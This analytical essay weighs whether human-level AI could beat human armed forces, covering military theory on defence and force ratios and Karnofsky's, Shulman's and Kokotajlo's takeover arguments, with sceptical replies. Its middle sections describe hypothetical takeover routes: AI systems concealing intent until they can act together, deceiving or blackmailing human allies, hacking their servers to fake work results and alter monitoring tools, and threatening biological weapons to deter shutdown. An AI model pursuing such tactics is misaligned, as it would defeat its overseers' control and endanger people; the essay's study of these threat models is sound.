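# Could machines of human-level ability win a war against human militaries?

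## What the question is, and why defenders usually hold an advantage

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for years over whether AI systems could defeat humanity by force. The familiar version of the argument involves superintelligence, meaning machines so much cleverer than people that they might invent weapons nobody could counter. A narrower question is whether AI systems with the skills of capable people, using weapons of the kind people already know how to build, would win a war against human armed forces.

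Human-level AI here means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a skilled person could do from a computer, and no more. It could plan an operation, write software, steer a drone over a radio link or run a supply office. Today's systems exceed skilled people at some tasks and fail at others, so the argument is about a hypothetical machine. Whether such a machine would have a motive for war is a separate question. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, also sets motive aside in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, because he thinks people should worry about anything able to defeat them before they know whether it would try.

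### Two different wars

The literature tends to conflate two kinds of war. In one, AI systems fight humanity as a whole. Karnofsky describes this kind, and by defeat he means that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained." The AI systems start without the support of any country. They have to get servers, factories and weapons while stopping people from switching them off, and every human government has a reason to oppose them.

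In the other war, a state with AI-run forces fights a state without them. Defence analysts mostly write about conflict between states, often with the United States and China in mind, as in an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book on military AI, the defence analyst Paul Scharre imagines war still "fought between humans but mediated by AI systems". A state with AI-run forces already owns ports, power stations and arms factories, and it can stop fighting once its opponent accepts terms.

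Evidence about one war applies only partly to the other. If a group of drones beats an infantry company in a trial, the result is relevant to battles in both wars. But it doesn't show who would build the next ten thousand drones, which a state could do far more easily than a population of AI copies on rented servers. It also isn't obvious which side would be attacking. AI systems that had taken over a data centre would be defending it against soldiers coming to cut its power, so whatever helps defenders could help the machines.

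### Where the defender's advantage comes from

The defender's advantage is whatever makes holding a position easier than taking it. The classic account is by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* after the Napoleonic Wars. According to *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (Biddle, 1989), Clausewitz thought a purely passive defence absurd. He described a defender who waits for the attacker to commit himself and tire, then hits back. In effect, he claimed that attacking second beats attacking first, which is plausible for several reasons.

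The defender's first advantage is cover, which stops bullets and fragments, and concealment, which hides troops from the enemy. A stone wall gives both, while a hedge gives only concealment. Clausewitz named three decisive advantages in battle (surprise, terrain, and attack from several sides at once) and held that only terrain belongs entirely to the defender.

Defenders with time to prepare can add to the advantages of the terrain by digging in, laying obstacles, and aiming their weapons at the places an attacker has to cross. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, spent decades compiling records of past battles and founded the Dupuy Institute. The institute reports his estimate that defence multiplies a force's strength by about 1.3 to more than 3, depending on the terrain and the time available for preparation. He estimated that even a hasty defence in gently rolling country with some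 vegetation increased a force's strength by more than half. Dupuy developed these values for his own combat models, so they are better treated as informed estimates than as measurements.

Defenders also know the ground. In a comment under The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), a former US Army officer posting as Mike says that, if there was time, his unit drove its own vehicles through the area it planned to cover with fire and timed how long they stayed in view. Attackers can seldom rehearse on the actual site. Clausewitz also counted the local population's support as an advantage for the defender, because it weakens an invading army but doesn't hinder the defender's counterattacks on home soil.

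Supply also favours the defender. An advancing army leaves garrisons behind, guards a lengthening supply route, loses men to disease and fatigue, and draws its food and ammunition from further away each week. The defender falls back towards his own depots and collects reinforcements. If the campaign lasts long enough, the attacker reaches what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where he has only enough strength left to hold what he has taken. The best time to strike him is then, before he has dug in, which is why Clausewitz saw merit in retreating into the interior and giving up land for a while.

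Last, an attacker has to move, and moving troops are easy to see and hit. According to Scharre, infantry crossing open ground against fixed defences in Napoleon's time faced an average of about two shots per soldier during the advance. By 1916, machine guns and better rifles had raised that to about 200. Britain lost 19,000 men on the first day of the Somme. Armies didn't find tactics that worked against such fire until early 1918, so the size of the defender's advantage depends on tactics as well as weapons.

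Clausewitz's contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini disagreed with him. Jomini thought the offensive was almost always the better choice in a single operation, particularly in strategy, because the attacker can concentrate most of his army at a decisive point. The two views can be reconciled. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who analysed combat mathematically in 1916, concluded that the defender has the advantage where the fighting happens, but the attacker benefits from choosing the place. An attacker who is weaker overall can still send far more men to one village than there are defending it.

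### The three-to-one rule

Soldiers often summarize the defender's advantage with the rule that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the place of attack to take a prepared position. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019) traces the rule to German doctrine in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, which supposedly required three to one against a defender of equal training, equipment and morale. Its source is a British official history published in 1948, so the evidence for this origin is second-hand.

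The US Army's versions of the ratio have varied. In 1955 it instructed umpires at its field exercises to let a unit advance only with a clear superiority of fire, generally three or four to one, and five to one or more against defenders behind cover with a clear view. Its 1976 field manual endorsed defending against odds of about three to one, but set the figure for attackers at six to one or higher. General William DePuy, who oversaw that manual, later wrote that Army analysts had found a ratio of 2.6 and that the Army preferred 3 as "a good round figure." A 1991 Army staff-college text said that a defender has roughly even odds of beating a force three times his size. The text offered this as a starting point for positioning troops, who could still receive reinforcements or withdraw. The Dupuy Institute complains that later Army publications repeat the ratio without that qualification.

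Scholars debated the rule in the 1980s, when the practical question was whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, argued in 1982 that it could. He calculated that the Warsaw Pact could achieve an overall advantage of at most about two to one, and overwhelming a defence took between three and five to one. Samuel Huntington replied that the overall ratio did not matter, because an attacker with mobility and surprise could exceed three to one wherever it chose to break through.

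Joshua Epstein made a more basic criticism of the 3:1 rule in 1988, that nobody had specified whether to count men, tanks, divisions or firepower. According to Christian, he also used Dupuy's battle records to show that attackers had reached their objectives in half of the engagements studied despite having the smaller force. Mearsheimer answered that the rule covered only breakthrough battles and that Epstein had mixed in other kinds. He argued that the defender chooses and fortifies the ground and positions his weapons, so he kills more than he loses, and an attacker without a much larger force must break off the attack. His main evidence was that professional armies had believed the rule since 1870, which doesn't show that it is true. Dupuy wrote the last article in the exchange, in 1989, defending his data against Mearsheimer, and the journal's editors then ended the debate, according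 to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016).

The Dupuy Institute's director, Christopher Lawrence, has since sorted 672 division-level engagements from 1904 to 1991, most of them from the Second World War, by the ratio of attackers to defenders. Here is the middle of the Institute's table.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 42% | 77 |
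| 1.00 to 1.49 | 55% | 150 |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 59% | 123 |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 71% | 56 |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 83% | 53 |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 69% | 48 |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 77% | 30 |
| 4.06 to 5.87 | 65% | 66 |

Attackers won more often than not even when they only slightly outnumbered defenders, so three to one is not a threshold for success. At three to one, the defender's chances were well below even.

Defending can confer an advantage that doesn't show in this record, because commanders choose when to attack. They attack when they have surprise, better troops or a weak spot in front of them, and they call off attacks that look hopeless, so the record over-represents attacks with something in their favour besides numbers. Troop quality alone can matter more than the ratio of attackers to defenders. In the 1943 battles around Kharkov and Kursk, German attackers with at least 1.9 times the defenders'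 numbers succeeded in all 21 cases, while Soviet attackers with 1.9 to 2.9 times the defenders' numbers failed in four of nine.

Dupuy also rejected the three-to-one rule but still held that defence was the stronger form of combat. He argued that the side with the greater combat power always turns out to have won, once the analyst has counted surprise, terrain, posture and troop quality. Christian is right to be wary of this argument, because the analyst assigns those values in hindsight and with a good deal of judgement. It seems that the defender's advantage is real but its size is poorly known. Claims that AI would cancel the three-to-one rule start from a figure that nobody has established.

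### Command, surveillance and the fog of war

Command and control is how a force gathers reports, decides what to do, and directs its units. It is limited mostly by human abilities. Scharre notes that armies put three to five units under each commander at each level, because nobody can direct a hundred subordinates at once. Many armies reduce the commander's workload through mission command, in which the commander sets the aim and local units choose how to reach it.

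Surveillance means finding and tracking the opponent's forces with cameras, radar, satellites, drones or intercepted signals. Fog of war is the uncertainty that remains about where the enemy is, what he is doing and, often, where one's own forces are. In the 1990s, after precision weapons succeeded in the Gulf War, some American officials and analysts expected new sensors to remove that uncertainty. In CSET's view, they misread what the war had shown.

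A mock battle shows how the three work together. Mike, the former officer, once led a company of ten tanks and four armoured carriers on a 100-kilometre night march to a position his battalion was to defend. Accidents, lost crews and thrown tracks left him with four tanks and one carrier. Two battalions attacked just as he arrived, and he judged that one was coming straight at him. His crews, firing lasers that registered hits, wiped it out in eight to ten minutes without a loss. An officer from the beaten side was astonished to learn afterwards that he had not faced a full company.

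He warns that he may be misremembering the story, and neighbouring companies were firing too. Still, the attackers had plenty of vehicles but didn't know that only four tanks stood in front of them, and they had to drive into view to find out anything. His rough arithmetic for a full company shows how dangerous that exposure is. Fourteen tanks, each firing four rounds a minute with a three-in-four chance of hitting and the same chance of destroying what they hit, would knock out about 31 vehicles a minute. An attacking column of 45 might stay in view for four minutes. The estimate leaves out the defenders' own losses, which would lower that rate.

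The breakdowns on the march were a failure of control, and because of them the defenders nearly lost the position before anyone had fired. With a drone overhead, the attackers might have seen how thin the defence was and taken the position.

Writers who expect machines to win, or who expect AI to change battle between states, name four things that would weaken defenders:

- Numbers. If one side can build and run fighting units cheaply enough, it can afford three to one, or ten to one, at whatever point it picks.
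- Coordination. Scharre expects AI systems to be able to direct hundreds or thousands of separately moving units towards one goal, with no ladder of commanders in between. Defenders who had sited their weapons to cover one approach would face attack from many directions at once.
- Sight. Software that sifts images and signals from a whole front would make concealment much harder to keep up, and would spare the attacker from advancing blind.
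- Speed. In a duel, a split second decides who shoots first. Across a front, what counts is the hours a defending commander needs to notice the main attack and move his reserves to meet it.

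## The case that human-level machines would win

The best-known argument that machines no cleverer than people could beat human armed forces relies mainly on the machines' numbers. Holden Karnofsky made it in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly imagined a superintelligence that could hack almost anything and manipulate people at will. Karnofsky doesn't dispute that case, but he thinks the danger would remain without superintelligence. AI systems with ordinary human skills might come to outnumber people and control more resources, which could be enough to defeat them.

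Karnofsky asks readers to assume that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. He considers only what would happen then. Whether many systems would really act as one side is a separate dispute.

### Counting the workers

Training a large AI system takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Once training ends, the developer can copy the system at almost no cost. The machines that trained the first human-level system could therefore run a great many copies of it.

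Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated how much computation it might take to build AI able to transform the economy. He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations (a one followed by thirty zeros) and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second. The sum is short:

10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

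A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of work, and the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. According to Karnofsky, that is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

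Karnofsky acknowledges that his inputs are uncertain. He assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure without changing the computing power for training lowers the total to about 32 million years. He replies that her central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his, since they also call for a bigger training run.

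### What a language model's training budget buys

A commenter on the copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* posted to the forum LessWrong tested this count against language models, which learn by predicting text. The commenter's rule of thumb was that running a model with as much computation as its training used produces about as much text as it was trained on. Hardware and methods could shift that amount tenfold either way, and a model trained on its data several times over would produce proportionately more.

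The rule follows from how developers estimate the computation a model needs. They measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and model size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because it also involves working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. The number of parameters cancels out, so the computation used to train a model is enough to run it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

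Suppose that a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, and that one worker's worth of thinking and writing takes 10 tokens a second.

- The budget buys 3 × 20 trillion = 60 trillion tokens.
- One worker running all year uses 10 × 31.6 million = 316 million tokens.
- 60 trillion ÷ 316 million gives about 190,000 worker-years.

Because these workers never sleep, they would do as much work as about 800,000 people on forty-hour weeks. Even so, the total is about 1,700 times smaller than Karnofsky's 10^16 seconds. To match his figure at these rates, a model would have to train on about 33 quadrillion tokens. The commenter guessed in 2022 that developers could find at most 100 to 1,000 times more data than they already used, and expected them to run short of data before computing power. The number of workers would then level off while each worker got better.

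The commenter was at first suspicious of Karnofsky's count but largely came to accept it. Another internet's worth of writing from a human-level system would matter a great deal. But a war depends on the size of the workforce, and 190,000 is roughly a tenth of the US armed forces, while Karnofsky's figure was a hundred times the size of those forces. The 190,000 is measured in worker-years, so if training took 100 days, the same hardware could run about 700,000 of these workers at once for another 100 days.

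Reinforcement learning has since weakened the link between text and training cost. The model practises tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, so developers can spend more on training without finding more text. The commenter had said that reinforcement learning could upset the estimate. A bigger training budget pays for more copies if each costs the same to run. But models trained this way often write out long reasoning before they answer, so 10 tokens a second may produce less finished work than it used to.

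Fleets have also grown. Companies now keep large numbers of chips running for customers and their own staff, so the number of copies needn't depend on the cost of one training run. If one company kept 30,000 human-level agents running on an internal platform all year, they would supply 30,000 worker-years, about a sixth of the illustration above and a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. But one company's fleet would be weak evidence of how many copies the world's chips could run.

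Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a number close to Karnofsky's by counting AI chips. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he estimated the output of existing factories at tens of millions of advanced AI chips a year, and assumed that each could run one AI worker as efficient as a person. Each AI worker might replace 40 people or more, because it would work 168 hours a week and know more than any human specialist. That gives the equivalent of hundreds of millions of human workers.

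Shulman's figure of 40 includes a factor of about four for longer working hours. The remaining factor of ten comes from his judgement that the AI workers would match or exceed the best people in the world, which the definition of human-level AI used here doesn't allow for. Without that factor of ten, 10 million chips would do the work of about 40 million people, if one chip can run one worker. It seems reasonable to expect somewhere between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of AI workers early on, and more later. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is possible but needs generous assumptions.

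A bigger difficulty is that none of these workers is a soldier. They could fly drones, but somebody has to build the drones. 300 million planners wouldn't change the ratio of forces at the place of attack until they had weapons to send there.

### From servers to open war

Karnofsky's appendix gives examples, which he calls speculative, of how AI copies running on servers might gain access to weapons. In his main version, people give them most of this access. Companies run huge numbers of copies because it is profitable, and over time they let AI systems advise managers, operate cars and robots, and perhaps fly military drones. Apart from a few scattered incidents, the AI systems behave while they wait for a chance to act together. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids local uprisings that would fail and waits until it sees a real chance of winning.

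Their weakness at this stage is that most servers sit in a few places. If people realised what was happening, they could bomb those sites or cut their power. The AI systems therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories without interference. He suggests several ways to get one:

- They could recruit people through deception, blackmail or honest offers of better treatment later. These allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property.
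- They could exploit security holes in a company's own servers and fake the results of their work, so that the company's data centre became the headquarters without anyone noticing.
- If they already operated enough military equipment, they could defend some territory openly, or offer a government a deal for its protection.

Once the machines have a base, they can use it to earn money, buy more computing power and build more factories. The base could also become dangerous to attack, as many small countries are today. Outsiders might see that the AI systems there wanted autonomy and were behaving badly, but not know how large the threat was. The systems could spread across several sites, some of them underground.

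From there Karnofsky sees three routes to victory, which the AI systems could combine. They could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, break into computers worldwide until they could disable or control most other equipment, or develop extremely powerful weapons such as engineered diseases. Once open conflict started, AI systems elsewhere would join in. People could shut down the ones they caught, but they would then lose their own servers and robots just when they needed them.

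He thinks restricting AI doesn't solve the problem. Even if people let human-level systems use only a small share of the world's computers, one escaped system could hack into some servers, copy itself a few times, and recruit people to rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like a group of traders renting machines to run financial models.

This plan avoids most of the defender's advantage, because in the early stages the machines hold a base and leave human governments to decide whether to attack it. Two of the three routes to victory also don't require winning battles, because disabled tanks can't defend anything and terrain doesn't stop a disease. So even if Karnofsky's argument is right, it does little to support the narrower claim that human-level AI would win battles through better coordination.

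The AI systems would also have to keep the plan secret for a long time, and a single careless ally or suspicious auditor could expose it. Karnofsky can answer that they would have many separate attempts, and that some failures wouldn't stop the rest. I think his comparison with revolutions supports his argument less than he suggests. Another commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* pointed out that slave revolts have historically failed and that owners who fear one take precautions.

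### Shulman's scenario

Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussing his post, so their scenarios are not independent. Shulman's gives more detail about the order of events. When Patel pressed him in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* on how a takeover would work, he started with computer security. Every tool for monitoring and correcting an AI system is software on a computer. If AI systems could hack the servers they ran on, they could alter those tools, and their developers would keep receiving good reports. Shulman thinks people could lose at that point, long before any fighting began.

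If the AI systems wait, rival states build robot factories and automated armies, because each fears falling behind the other. To take over, the AI systems running those armies would then only have to disobey an order. Shulman estimates that the plants that now make over 60 million cars a year could instead make a billion human-sized robots, about 17 for each car. Until there were enough robots, people wearing headsets could do the manual work under AI direction. The AI systems would therefore depend on human industry for some time.

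The AI systems might also move early, to avoid being discovered or replaced by newer systems. They would then favour methods that need knowledge more than equipment. Shulman mentions stealing money, as North Korea does, though he says tens of billions of dollars wouldn't pay for a national army. Biological weapons need far less equipment than nuclear ones, and a credible threat to release one might stop governments from destroying the AI systems' servers. They could also offer technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for land, workers and protection.

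Better software could then strengthen those allies' existing forces. Shulman's example is the US invasions of Iraq. He cited a loss ratio of about 100 to 1 from memory and credited much of it to accurate weapons, though American forces also had many other advantages there.

Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces in both wars could destroy any fixed position but failed to suppress insurgents while observing legal and ethical limits. An AI force without those limits, he argued, could watch people through their own phones and cameras. He distinguishes winning battles from controlling a population, but he assumes that surveillance on that scale would work.

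Much of the scenario also goes beyond human-level AI. Shulman expects that by the time AI systems have every human ability, plus the speed and copying of software, a rapid rise in AI capability will be well under way. In his scenario, they are superhuman at negotiation and biology. But he treats the abilities of effective human politicians as a lower bound, and hacking, bribery and deals with weak states require no more than that. The robot armies and new weapons are harder to justify without the faster research he assumes.

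### The conquistadors as a precedent

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s are a historical model for the idea that a small force can win by collecting allies. Daniel Kokotajlo used them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) to argue that an AI system wouldn't need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire he faced had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The Aztecs drove him out in 1520, killing many of his men. He came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors who resented Aztec rule, and took the city.

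Cortés began with a tiny force, but he won the final battle with a much larger army, at least 98% of which was local. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000, so the attackers may have outnumbered them by more than two to one or been outnumbered by nearly four to one.

In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely diplomatic. A newcomer wins a small fight, attracts allies who want to be on the winning side, and uses them in the next fight. For AI, he imagines one group of people with AI advisers defeating other groups, and the advisers ending up in charge.

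His other cases are Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in an ambush and ruled through him and then through puppet emperors, but Spain did not secure the region until 1572. Afonso fought opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did, but he wanted only to hold strategic ports, a much smaller aim than ruling an empire.

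Critics including Matthew Barnett objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox killed many people on both sides in Mexico, and the Incas were suffering from both an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. He pointed out that no plague had helped Afonso, and argued that the American empires would still have far outnumbered their invaders even after losing 90% of their people.

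Barnett answered that, besides reducing numbers, an epidemic kills commanders, leaves survivors sick or caring for others, and breaks the chain of command, so an empire that has lost most of its people may be unable to fight as an empire. This seems right, although disease can't explain everything, since Cortés had gained allies before smallpox spread. It matters for the analogy because a modern state with working command and control would be a harder target than either empire was in its crisis. *How did 168 Spanish Conquistadores Capture an Empire?*, an account from outside the AI debate, lists disease, local alliances and the shock of unfamiliar guns and horses as Pizarro's advantages.

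Kokotajlo also expected the objection that he had chosen only successful conquests. He replied that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades were unlikely to be luck, and that he had predicted a third case from the first two before he searched for it and found Afonso. But he was searching for another success, so the search couldn't show how often such expeditions failed. When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved or otherwise died. He didn't know how expeditions elsewhere had fared. Cortés and Pizarro came close to the same fate, and the three successes share so much background that they are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be.

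The analogy is weakest on the source of the conquerors' advantage. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have taken Mexico, so he credits strategic and diplomatic skill as well as technology. He thinks that skill came from experience, since the Portuguese had spent a century seizing African ports and Pizarro could copy Cortés. An AI system would have no experience of conquest. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, but a human-level system by definition wouldn't have greater intelligence. Its advantage would have to come from numbers, pooled knowledge or better military software, and human armies could use much of that software too.

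## The case that machines would not win so easily

Sceptics doubt that numbers and better software would be enough for machines to win. Some argue that tactics matter more than equipment, others that armies need years to get much out of a new technology, and others that people would have AI systems on their own side. Only the last group was responding to Karnofsky. The first two groups wrote about human armies, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to machines.

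### How an army fights

Stephen Biddle, the political scientist whose 1989 survey set out Clausewitz's case for the defender, made the argument from tactics in his book *Military Power* (2004). He asked why some armies since 1900 have taken ground with bearable losses while others with similar weapons failed. He attributes the difference to force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1918 the better armies had worked out methods for surviving modern firepower, which Biddle calls the modern system.

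Attackers who use the modern system spread out and move in small groups between pieces of cover, while artillery and machine guns keep the defenders' heads down. Defenders who use it dig in and hide, arrange their positions several kilometres deep, and keep troops in reserve to counterattack. Biddle doesn't think better weapons have made these methods obsolete. Weapons with longer range and greater accuracy mostly kill troops who expose themselves, so they widen the gap between armies that have mastered the methods and armies that haven't.

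The 1991 Gulf War is a hard case for this theory because technology appears to have won it. The American-led coalition had about 795,000 troops and lost about 240 to enemy action. In a 1996 article, Biddle gave the loss rate as fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its 1967 war. Shulman credits accurate weapons with much of the American success in Iraq. But Biddle noted that coalition units with old equipment also had few losses. Some US Marines fought in tanks of a 1960s design and others in thinly armoured vehicles.

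The Iraqis had also made serious mistakes. Many crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand didn't stop American shells, and it showed gunners where to aim. Iraqi outposts often failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. In the battle of 73 Easting, an American unit with nine tanks destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes. In Biddle's computer simulations, the attackers' losses rose sharply when the Iraqis prepared properly, even though the attackers kept all their technology. He concluded that advanced weapons and Iraqi errors had each made the other far more damaging.

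Biddle applied the same reasoning to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. Both sides had drones, satellite images and precision missiles, yet the results varied with how the defenders had prepared. Ukraine broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022. The following summer it made little progress in the south, where the Russians had laid deep minefields and kept reserves behind their trenches. Biddle added that heavy tank losses were not new, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of the year. Both armies have relied much more on attack drones since he wrote, so the essay can't show whether his theory still holds.

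A more recent war also shows that firepower alone doesn't bring victory. Scharre (2026), in *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an essay published in Arabic translation by Arab48, describes the 39-day American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. US forces controlled the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and controlled the Strait of Hormuz when he wrote the essay. The United States was far stronger but didn't achieve its aims.

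This only partly supports Biddle, because an air campaign can fail to change a government's behaviour however well the pilots fly. Scharre himself blames the spread of cheap drones and AI, which let weaker forces hit bases far behind the front. The same change could help an AI force that began with few weapons and hurt a human military that depended on a few expensive aircraft, as it hurt the Americans. One Iranian missile attack destroyed a $300 million radar aircraft and left the United States with only 15 of that type.

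Biddle's account is an argument against assuming that the side with more or newer equipment will win. It also implies that machines would have an advantage if they used their forces better than people did, which they might. The modern system is difficult because it requires hundreds of small groups to act sensibly under fire without waiting for orders. Soldiers need long training for this, and frightened soldiers bunch together or stop moving. A machine crew needn't feel fear, and its makers could copy one well-trained crew into every vehicle they had.

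Skill at a computer doesn't guarantee skill on a battlefield. A system might know exactly how infantry should cross a field and still have no robot that can crawl along a ditch. Nobody has yet worked out the best tactics for an army of machines. In the First World War, armies took more than three years to work out new tactics. If the machines pooled their knowledge, every copy could learn a lesson as soon as one copy had learned it, but that first copy would still have to learn it against an enemy who was also adapting.

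Karnofsky's count of workers leaves out how well those workers would fight. Even a much larger machine force might suffer heavy losses with each advance against defenders who had hidden well and prepared in depth. Biddle's Gulf War case is less comforting for human armies that aren't so well prepared, since the Iraqis' mistakes were ordinary ones and an enemy with better sights and guns exploited nearly all of them.

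### Armies that change slowly

A related argument is that new technology does little for an army until the army reorganises around it. Defence analysts use the term "revolution in military affairs" for new methods and organisation, often driven by technology, that together make older ways of fighting obsolete. According to CSET, the idea grew out of the work of Soviet theorists in the 1980s, who feared that American sensors linked to accurate weapons would cancel the Soviet advantage in troop numbers. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted their idea and insisted that technology only makes a revolution possible, and that somebody then has to invent new ways of using it and, often, new kinds of units.

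CSET's examples come from the period around the Second World War. Germany put its tanks into separate formations so that they no longer had to keep pace with soldiers on foot. The American and Japanese navies both had the most advanced aircraft carriers of their time, but the Americans developed better ways of organising and using them, which CSET says gave them a decisive advantage. American shipyards also built far more carriers than Japan's during the war, which complicates the carrier example.

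*The "AI RMA"*, Daniels's paper for CSET, looks for four kinds of change: in the technology, in the military systems that use it, in methods of fighting, and in organisation. It found rapid but uneven progress in the technology, some progress in military systems, and very little in methods or organisation. Neither the United States nor China had changed the structure of its forces because of AI. The paper concludes that in the near term AI will more likely complete the older revolution, by connecting sensors to weapons, than start a new one. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign affairs, notes that military revolutions have often turned out less radical than their supporters expected.

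CSET's assessment dates from 2024 or earlier, and AI has advanced a lot since, so its claim that AI systems fail outside the conditions they trained in is a poor guide to what human-level AI could do. Its point about organisation holds up better, because smarter software doesn't by itself reorganise a brigade. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the American system of military staffs back 200 years to Napoleon's time and recommends smaller staffs built around AI. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) describes how much human units rely on familiarity. In the best units, a soldier can recognise another in the dark by his outline and walk, and good staffs learn their commander's habits over time. An AI system added to such a group would have to fit in with people who already know each other well.

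Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar argument about the whole economy in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products as separate processes. They argue that adoption can only go as fast as people and institutions change, and that it is slowest where mistakes cost lives. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factories around electric power.

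Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do, which they call capability, from power, which is roughly its ability to change the world around it. An AI system might be able to plan an excellent air campaign, but it has no power over aircraft until somebody connects it to them and lets it give orders. People can therefore limit the danger by controlling access, even if they can't stop the systems from becoming more capable.

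This directly challenges Karnofsky's main scenario, in which AI systems get most of their access to weapons from people who find it useful to grant it. If armies adopt AI slowly, the systems will have fewer drones to turn on their owners. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. War also makes institutions accept risk faster. A government that is losing territory may hand control to AI within weeks, while a hospital can wait ten years for better evidence about a diagnostic tool.

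Slow adoption could hurt the human side as much as the machines. A human army that took 15 years to reorganise would fight AI with the methods of the previous war. An AI force starting from nothing would have no outdated units to disband and no generals defending their careers, although it would still have to find out which methods worked. Karnofsky imagines a single system escaping in a world that restricts AI. Slow adoption would leave fewer weapons and robots within that system's reach, but the system could still hack or rent servers.

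### AI systems on the human side

The argument most specific to Karnofsky's scenario is that many companies and governments would own AI systems and could use them against any system that attacked. Owners would also have strong reasons to keep their systems obedient. A commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* expected companies to use AI for most of this supervision, and to do it well. One AI system might check another's work, search its messages for signs of a plot, or use interpretability tools to examine what is happening inside it.

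The same commenter argued that the owners of AI systems would have an advantage over systems that conspired together, because a company can inspect its own model but has no obvious reason to let a rival's model inspect it. Theories of AI collusion often assume that the systems could inspect each other's code to learn which ones to trust. Karnofsky replied that the commenter's argument assumes powerful methods for making AI systems behave as intended, and that there is no consensus that such methods will exist.

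The commenter answered that the point held however powerful the methods were, because anything that helped AI systems trust each other would probably help their overseers too. Karnofsky's essay had suggested that the systems might coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. The commenter asked what would stop a person from posing as an AI system and asking about the plan, or stop the overseers from reading the mail. If trust between AI systems and control by their owners are related problems, a story in which the first is easy and the second is nearly impossible needs an explanation. This seems right, and the essay doesn't provide one, because it assumes that the systems can coordinate.

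Two other commenters doubted that supervision would keep up. One thought companies in a hurry would put a competitive edge ahead of careful checking, and the other expected a system much smarter than the supervision tools to outwit them. A third asked why people wouldn't use each advance in AI to improve the tools as well. At human level, the overseers have a fair chance because they would be about as clever as the systems they watched. Their position is weaker if they run on the same computers as those systems, because of the hacking that Shulman describes.

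Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many owners protects people only if the AI systems stay on their owners' sides. If the systems have goals that conflict with human goals and are willing to work together, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of people, regardless of which company or country each system belongs to. One commenter saw no reason why people couldn't set good AI systems against bad ones. Karnofsky said he would feel "extremely nervous" if his main hope of avoiding catastrophe were that hostile systems would fail to team up.

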